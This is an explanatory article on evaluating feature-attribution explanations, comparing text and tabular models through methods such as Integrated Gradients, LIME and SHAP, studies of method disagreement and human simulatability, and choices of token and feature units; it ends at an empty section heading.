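# Why explanations of text models are harder to evaluate than explanations of tabular models

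## What does it mean to test an explanation of a prediction?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced the output it did. A model here is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a loan applicant's details into a credit score, or a film review into a verdict of positive or negative. A person can follow a small model by hand, but a large one contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out why one applicant scored badly just by reading them.

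Feature attribution, one of the most widely used kinds of explanation, gives each part of the input (each *feature*) a score for its contribution to the output. For the loan applicant, the scores might show that income counted strongly in favour and age slightly against. For the review, the scores usually appear as coloured words, which is why Sun (2026) calls them highlight explanations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

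The scores in an explanation come from a second computation on top of the model, which can go wrong or measure something other than what the user wanted to know. Different methods often give quite different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. So the explanations need testing as well as the models. How to test them depends a good deal on whether the input is a table row or text.

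### Rows and sentences

A tabular model takes a row with a fixed set of named columns. If the first column is income and the second is age, that holds for every applicant the model scores. Analysts often put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In these standardised units, 0 is the average and 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above it.

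Text has to be converted to numbers before a model can process it, so software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common procedure is byte pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces.

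The model represents each token in the resulting vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, and learned an embedding of 512 numbers for each token during training. A six-token sentence therefore enters such a model as six lists of 512 numbers, and a sixty-token sentence as sixty lists.

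Inside a transformer the tokens do not stay separate. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, describes the central step, attention, as a weighted average. The new vector at position $n$ is

$$y_n = \sum_{n'} A_{n',n}\, x_{n'}$$

where $x_{n'}$ is the current vector at position $n'$ and the weights $A_{n',n}$ add up to 1. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so how much "not" feeds into "bad" depends on the sentence in hand. A second step then transforms the vector at each position on its own, and the model repeats the pair of steps layer after layer.

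One attention step can link any two positions, however far apart, though some models block links to later tokens. An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal to each embedding. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "bad" also carries information about the words around it.

### Four ways to compute the scores

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The simplest score for feature $i$ is the gradient,

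$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

which measures how fast the output would change if $x_i$ moved a little. Many people multiply it by $x_i$, by analogy with linear models, where a coefficient times a value gives that feature's share of the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of how gradients fail as explanations. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that it alone produced.

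Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$, a supposedly uninformative input with which to compare the real one. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the correct value. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 evenly spaced points along the line is usually enough to approximate the integral.

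LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradients and works on any model whose output one can query. It describes the input by on/off switches; for text, each switch stands for a word that is present or absent. The procedure turns off random subsets of the switches, runs the model on each altered input, gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results by minimising

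$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is a pattern of on-off switches, $z$ is the corresponding altered input, $\pi_x(z)$ weights $z$ by its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear $g$, whose coefficients are the scores, and capped the number of words it could use.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features join one at a time, each takes credit for the change in output when it joins, and the method averages that credit over every possible order of joining:

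$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values. They also proved that for any fixed choice of $v$, only these scores satisfy three conditions they thought desirable, including that the scores account exactly for the output. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey, so software uses sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model instead.

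Two of these methods can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute half of it to each feature. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, so anyone testing an attribution has to specify what the scores should measure.

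### An applicant and a film review

For a linear tabular model the trouble disappears. Suppose a lender's score is

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} + 1 \times \text{age}$$

in standardised units, and an applicant stands at (1.5, −0.5): well above average in income, a little below in age. The score is 2.5. The baseline is zero in both columns, the average applicant, who scores 0. Income contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 and age contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the two add up to 2.5.

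The methods all give 3.0 and −0.5. The gradients are 2 and 1, and multiplying them by the values gives these numbers. Integrated Gradients gives the same result because the gradients are constant along the path from the baseline. For Shapley values, the order in which features are added makes no difference, and Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, weight × (value − average), gives the same numbers if we treat income and age as independent. LIME does too if "off" means "set to the average" and the penalty doesn't shrink either feature's weight or drop either feature.

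Anyone can check the answer by setting income to the average. The score falls from 2.5 to −0.5, a drop of exactly 3.0, and the altered row still describes an ordinary person. A different baseline would change the contributions, but we can calculate how. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 1 and an average age, income contributes 1.0 and age still contributes −0.5.

Suppose a transformer outputs the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "The acting was not bad." If each word is a single token, this review has six features, including the full stop. The next review may have forty, and its fifth will be something other than "bad". The reviews therefore don't share a column whose average could serve as a baseline.

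There is also no fixed weight to look up for "bad", like the 2 for income. "Bad" probably lowers the score in most reviews, but here it follows "not". In an invented example, the model gives 0.7 to the full sentence, 0.1 without "not", 0.4 without "bad" and 0.5 without either, with the other words left in place. Adding "bad" when "not" is absent moves the output from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −0.4. Adding it when "not" is present moves the output from 0.4 to 0.7, a change of +0.3. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of these two changes, −0.05, while "not" gets 0.25.

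The values correctly sum to 0.2, the rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but someone who saw only the −0.05 would conclude that "bad" hardly mattered. The linear score is the easiest case, but a tabular model that multiplies income by age can cause the same kind of problem. In language, this kind of dependence occurs even in very ordinary sentences.

To get numbers like the invented ones, somebody must also decide what the review looks like with a word removed. Cutting "not" from "The acting was not bad" leaves "The acting was bad", which is grammatical but means the opposite. Cutting "bad" leaves "The acting was not", which is barely a sentence. Neither edit is much like setting income to its average in a table.

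Multiplying the gradient by the value also doesn't give an obvious single score for "bad", because the word's value is a list of several hundred numbers and the gradient is another list of the same length. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways researchers reduce the gradient to one score per token: its mean, the sum of its absolute values, its Euclidean length, or its dot product with the embedding. The sum of absolute values and the Euclidean length are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

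Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, and the usual suggestion is an embedding of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a valid text input, but they found that it worked well.

These choices affect the results. Bastings and colleagues ran four methods on one film review and one sentiment model. The Euclidean length of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names in the review could not have confirmed or ruled that out from these scores. We can settle such a disagreement for the loan applicant by looking at the formula, but the sentiment model has no formula short enough to inspect, and nobody knows the correct scores in advance.

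### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They warned against judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which is tempting when there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. For example, a highlight on "not bad" is plausible because a human reader would rely on those words, but it is faithful only if the model relied on them too.

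Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing in it prompts the judge to doubt it. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since people who already understood the model would not need one. They reject human-provided labels as a measure of faithfulness because these describe what the model ought to do, and an explanation must cover the model's errors as well.

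An explanation can also be useful without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust predictions with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would not describe the model accurately. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as a third quality, separate from the other two.

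Someone debugging a model needs an explanation to be faithful above all. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation designed to look reasonable would have picked out religious vocabulary and failed to reveal the fault.

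Auditors have a similar need, sometimes because of a legal requirement. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the regulation and the purposes of the underlying legislation require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. A reason that is merely believable could lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

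Faithfulness is hard to measure. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to a specified family of changes to the input, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. The first condition is hard to meet for any complex model. A test that deletes a word from a review may fail the second, because few models train on sentences with missing words.

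Which explanation rates better depends partly on the measure a developer chooses. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established measures of faithfulness and prove that any two of them can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

Researchers use three broad kinds of test. A deletion test removes or replaces features that an explanation ranks high or low and measures how the model's output changes. In a comparison with a known answer, the experimenter arranges in advance what the model relies on, for instance by planting a token that gives away the label, and checks whether the explanation ranks that token first. Tests with people measure whether readers find an explanation convincing, or whether it helps them do something, such as predict the model's output on a new input.

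## What do experiments on both text and tables show?

If text makes explanations harder to evaluate, the same test should give different results on text and on tables, but few researchers have run one on both. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, measured how much attribution methods contradict one another on each kind of data. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The methods disagreed more on text, and explanations helped people less. However, part of the gap in disagreement comes from the arithmetic of the measurement, and the gap in people's predictions is within the margin of error.

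### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They compared which features came top (usually the first 5 to 10), in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan denial. The data scientists didn't mind differences in the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

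From the interviews the researchers built six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations $a$ and $b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $a$, ignoring sign. Rank agreement is stricter, and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Suppose one method ranks a defendant's prior offences first, age second and time in jail third, while another swaps the first two. With $k = 3$, the feature agreement is 1, but the rank agreement is 1/3, since only time in jail has the same position in both rankings. Rank correlation compares two complete rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

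For tables, Krishna and colleagues used COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For text, they used AG News, a collection of short news texts that a model sorts into four topics. The text model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order and carries a running summary forward. They compared six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input.

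Krishna and colleagues saw more disagreement between explanation methods overall on text than on tables. On AG News, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, especially between gradient methods, and reached 0.61 for gradient and gradient times input.

The explanation methods also disagreed on tables. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple linear model.

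Practitioners also had no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations of a table row. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations that disagreed about a COMPAS prediction and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility.

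### How much agreement chance predicts

Suppose two methods ranked $d$ features at random. Each feature in one method's top $k$ would have a $k/d$ chance of being in the other's, so the expected feature agreement is $k/d$. The feature at a given position in one ranking would have a $1/d$ chance of holding the same position in the other, so the expected rank agreement is $1/d$, whatever $k$ is.

| Dataset | Features | $k$ | Feature agreement by chance | Rank agreement by chance |
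|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| German Credit | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AG News | about 44 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 features in their main comparison on COMPAS, which has seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 even if the methods are unrelated. They counted anything under 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, a threshold barely above the average agreement between random rankings.

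Random rankings of the COMPAS features would score 0.14 on rank agreement, which is higher than most pairs of real methods scored on AG News. But a text pair that scores 0.1 is at more than four times its own chance level. On feature agreement, the text pair that scored 0.61 is 0.36 above chance, which is 48% of the 0.75 between chance and perfect agreement. Two methods on COMPAS would need to score 0.85 to do as well. Comparing raw scores therefore exaggerates the difference between text and tables, and it greatly exaggerates the difference in rank agreement.

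Krishna and colleagues similarly suggested that, within the tabular data, German Credit showed more disagreement than COMPAS because more features allow more possible rankings. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024), which compares explanation methods on tables, warns that a $k$ close to the number of features can inflate the overlap, and it leaves out a dataset with only four features.

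The problem affects proposed remedies for disagreement too. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) compared four explanation methods that scored each sentence, using 500 articles from each of two news collections. Splitting each article into segments and explaining each one separately increased agreement. A segment has fewer sentences than a whole article, so random rankings would also have agreed somewhat more.

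Rank correlation avoids this flaw because random rankings have an average correlation of zero, however many features there are. On AG News, the average correlation with the other methods was weak, at 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for KernelSHAP. To test whether the number of features alone could explain this, Krishna and colleagues added two larger tables, the biggest with 128 features. Going from 7 features to 128 did not drastically change the correlations overall, which suggests that the number of features doesn't fully explain the weak correlations on text.

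But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the 128-feature table, so the number of features may explain part of their poor results on text. Both methods estimate scores from a sample of altered inputs. Krishna and colleagues used 2,000 samples per prediction for COMPAS and German Credit and 500 for AG News, after checking that more samples made little difference.

The negative correlations on COMPAS also need careful interpretation, because a few negative values are much easier to get on a short feature list. For unrelated rankings of $d$ features, the standard deviation of the rank correlation is $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, or 0.41 with seven features and 0.15 with 44. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that, for repeated runs of SHAP on a single input, whether disagreement is visible at all can depend on the measure and on what the disagreement is compared with.

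### Agreement is not correctness

Even a fair measure of agreement would not show which scores are right. On the flat part of Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature example, SmoothGrad with little noise gives the same misleading zero as the plain gradient, so the two methods agree but are both wrong. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do on the minimum of two numbers.

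Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same value function, baseline, path and way of altering the input. Krishna and colleagues compared the plain gradient with KernelSHAP, among other pairs. That comparison doesn't meet the condition, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while KernelSHAP measures the effect of making features unknown. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a condition resembling faithfulness together, so better software won't eliminate disagreement.

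*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) responded to researchers who used agreement as evidence of correctness. Those researchers had tested attention weights, the numbers that govern how much one token feeds into another, by checking whether the weights ranked tokens as attribution methods did. Neely and colleagues ran five attribution methods on five text datasets and found that the methods often disagreed with one another, so a low correlation with them is hardly evidence against attention weights.

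Neely and colleagues also show how rank correlation can mislead on text. Almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically" in one short film review, and their heatmaps looked fairly similar, but the average correlation between their rankings was 0.01. Correlating complete rankings counts the order of the filler words as much as the order of the words that matter, and a sentence can contain many filler words. Comparing only the top words would avoid this but bring back the problem with chance. Neely and colleagues conclude that without an external standard, correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They recommend asking people whether explanations match human intuition, which has its own problems as a test of faithfulness.

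In their results, agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the model. They compared a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, with DistilBERT, a small transformer. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. On long film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.65 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Another method, DeepLIFT, compares the model's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. On shorter reviews, it correlated with Integrated Gradients at 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

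These differences within text are large, even though the reviews and methods were the same. The task mattered too. With the LSTM, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.50 and 0.65 on the two sets of film reviews, but only 0.21 to 0.33 on three tasks in which the model compared two sentences or questions. Krishna and colleagues used one text dataset and one text model, which was not a transformer. Their AG News results could have looked considerably better or worse with a different dataset or model, so we can't attribute the whole remaining gap to text itself.

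### Can people predict the model?

Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Measuring simulatability lets researchers score explanations of text and tabular models in the same units, percentage points of correct predictions.

The experiments used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a participant studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same test inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, the participant saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input. A second round repeated this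 with an explanation of the original prediction. In both tests, the improvement from the first round to the second measured the effect of the explanations.

The design ruled out several ways of scoring well without understanding the model. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, which would give away the answer to a test item, so Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They also chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Otherwise, participants could have matched an accurate model most of the time just by judging for themselves whether a review was positive. Participants had to answer every item, so a method couldn't benefit from explanations that applied to only a few inputs.

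Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 responses. The text model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the tabular model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the prediction. Prototype shows the most similar example from a stored set, and Decision Boundary shows small edits that flip the prediction. Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points with its 95% margin.

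| Explanation | Change on text | Change on tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tables is the only statistically significant change (p = .014). On text it gained 0.99 points (p = .834). It is tempting to conclude that LIME works on tables and fails on text, but a significant result next to a non-significant one does not mean that the two differ significantly. The difference is 10.26 points. If we treat the two estimates as independent, its margin is

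$$\sqrt{8.83^2 + 9.58^2} \approx 13.0$$

The interval for the difference therefore runs from about −3 to +23 points, and the p-value is roughly .12. LIME may well help much more on tables, but these data are also compatible with no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, Hase and Bansal would have needed about three and a half times as many responses in each condition, with proportionally more participants and test items.

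The significant result is a little fragile. If none of the ten combinations of method and data type had a real effect, the probability of at least one p-value of .014 or lower would still be around 13%. Two of the five methods did better on text than on tables, though only by a few points. Averaged over all five, the gain was 1.7 points on text and 4.7 on tables. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals are wide.

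People also predicted the tabular model correctly more often before they saw any explanation, 70.7% of the time against 62.7% for the text model. Explanations can't have caused this 8-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 10 points. It may just reflect the two models and tasks. The study used one dataset of each kind, with a bidirectional LSTM for text and a small network with two hidden layers for tables.

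The Prototype method measured importance differently for text and tables. To score a word, it replaced the word's embedding with zeros. To score a table column, it averaged the model's output over likely values of that column given the others because, Hase and Bansal note, a tabular variable can never take a meaningless value.

The altered reviews were also oddly worded. In one, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's verdict changed from positive to negative. LIME's explanation of the original gave every listed word a tiny weight, including the three that changed, so nobody could have predicted the switch from it. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations of various kinds. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real review would use such wording, but defend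 the test because a model must give some output for any input.

LIME may have helped more with tables because every row has the same columns. A participant who learns from one row that education counts strongly can use that in the next, but learning that "funny" counted strongly doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. This difference would matter in forward simulation, where participants had to apply what they learned from 16 explained examples to new ones. However, Hase and Bansal's main results break the responses down by data type or by kind of test, but not by both together, so they can't show whether LIME's advantage on tables arose in this way.

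Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They generally gave higher ratings on tables, where LIME averaged 5.4, compared with 4.8 on text. But for both kinds of data, the ratings did not detectably predict whether the same person got the next answer right, so asking people for their opinion would not have been a good substitute for testing them.

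### Later comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles and found that a model's help with decisions was more effective on text than on tabular data. However, adding explanations to the model's advice made no detectable difference, so the advantage on text may come from the advice. The tasks also differed, since the text tasks included detecting deception and the tabular ones included predicting reoffending. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles and also found that explanations added little to advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

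These meta-analyses measure the quality of people's decisions. Someone can make better decisions by following an accurate model without being able to predict its outputs, so the meta-analyses don't directly contradict Hase and Bansal. But they do make it harder to claim that text is worse on every measure.

A benchmark can include both text and tables without comparing them. *DeepFaith* (2025) tests explanation methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, and reports each method's average rank on ten measures of faithfulness. Ranks only compare methods within a task, so they would not show whether every method did well on tables and badly on text.

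Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, come closer to a direct comparison. They showed 128 people charts from explanation methods, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the effect did not differ significantly between data types (p = .100). But there was one text scenario and five tabular ones, so the comparison again depends on a single text. They also measured how well people felt they understood, and ratings of this kind did not predict correct answers in Hase and Bansal's study.

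Simulation tests have moved towards language models and the explanations they write themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps Hase and Bansal's two rounds, before and after explanations, but uses language models as well as people to make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares attribution scores put into words with a model's own account of its reasons. Neither paper compares text with tables. Using a language model as the test subject makes large samples practical, which would help with the wide margins of error, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can make the right prediction without using the explanation. Even a useless explanation would then appear to pass.

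## What counts as a feature in a text, and what is a small change to it?

In tabular data, the features and the meaning of a small change to one are defined in advance. Income, for example, is a single number with the same meaning in every row, and it can rise by 1%. Anyone who explains or tests a text model has to choose which units to score and what kind of change counts as small. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two words, and sometimes the ranking of two explanation methods.

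### From hundreds of numbers to one score

Gradient methods give each token one number per embedding dimension, and the usual ways of reducing these to a single score can disagree. Suppose the embedding had only three dimensions, and gradient times input gave these invented contributions for two words in a review:

| Token | Contributions | Sum | Mean | Sum of absolute values (L1) | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
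| plot | 0.6, −0.6, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| fresh | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. "Fresh" matters four times as much as "plot" by the plain sum, but "plot" matters about three and a half times as much as "fresh" by the L2 norm, because the positive and negative contributions of "plot" no longer cancel.

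Summing a token's scores over its embedding dimensions measures the token's contribution. With Integrated Gradients, the token scores then still add up as completeness requires. A norm of the token's gradient instead measures sensitivity and needs no baseline. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* that this norm gives the largest effect a small shift of the token's embedding could have. If $g$ is the gradient for one token, a shift $\delta$ changes the output by about $g \cdot \delta$, so the largest change from a shift of length $\varepsilon$ is about $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$.

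A numerical column in a table has only one contribution, so the sum and the mean are the same and a norm just removes the sign. For text, the rule for combining contributions can matter more than the explanation method. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, studied multilingual models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran the models on English sentence pairs and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, matched the words across languages, and correlated their scores. They reasoned that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores, because the two inputs mean the same thing.

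For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 using the mean over dimensions and 0.72 using the L2 norm. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.19 using the mean and 0.61 using the L2 norm. The plain gradient scored 0.57 either way, because the version tested took absolute values before averaging. In a different test, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to replace before the prediction changed. The L2 norm usually did much better than gradient times input in that test too.

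But scores can be consistent across translations without being faithful to the model. Scores that rose with word length and ignored the model would probably also correlate across translations. Zafar and colleagues compared the scores from a trained classifier with those from a copy whose final layers had random parameters. They measured the overlap between the top-scoring quarter of tokens in each (shared tokens divided by tokens in either set). When tokens were scored by the L2 norm of the plain gradient, the average overlap was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between two trained copies. These scores therefore seem to depend little on what the final layers had learned.

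### From tokens to words and sentences

A token may be only part of a word. In an example from *DePass* (2025), the tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia", and the score is spread over both. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) shows two explanations of a review that calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest". Both highlight "junk", but one also highlights "gr" and the other "ea", which are both parts of "greasiest". The explanations therefore share only one of their two highlighted tokens, even though they highlight the same words.

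*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the SHAP values of a word's pieces to get a score for the word, because adding them keeps the overall total unchanged. The software still has to find the word boundaries, and that paper needed extra rules for strings like "nationalismfueled". Other work on generated text averages the pieces' scores or takes the largest, which *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) criticises as too simple. Merging the scores also loses information, since a high score on one piece may show which part of a name triggered the model's memory of the whole.

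The same choice comes up for sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get a score for each sentence. A twenty-token sentence in which one token scores 0.6 and the rest score zero has a higher sum than a four-token sentence whose tokens score 0.1 each (0.6 to 0.4), but a lower mean (0.03 to 0.10).

Sometimes the natural unit is a phrase. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, explained a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on goals and achieving them. In "not lazy", the word "not" received most of the score. They used grammar software to group related words and added up the scores within each group. They also zeroed any score whose sign opposed the overall rating and hid scores below the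 average. The result is easier to read, but some of its plausibility comes from leaving out whatever counted against the prediction, which makes it less faithful to the model.

### Learned features as the unit

Researchers can also score features inside the model instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Feature 1,000 is then the same feature in every review, like a column in a table, although people still have to work out what it represents.

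In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a set of 32,768 such features from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained a small network to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from 116 of the features, then scored those features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The rank correlations between the three methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

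To check the scores, they increased each feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The size of the shift correlated with the scores at only 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the methods detectably predicted the direction of the shift. However, the scores explained the small network, while the interventions measured GPT-2. The two may use the same features differently, which could account for some of the mismatch even if every score is right about the small network.

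Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment at a known place, then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. A fixed set of features therefore makes scores easier to compare between texts but not easier to verify.

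### What lies between two words

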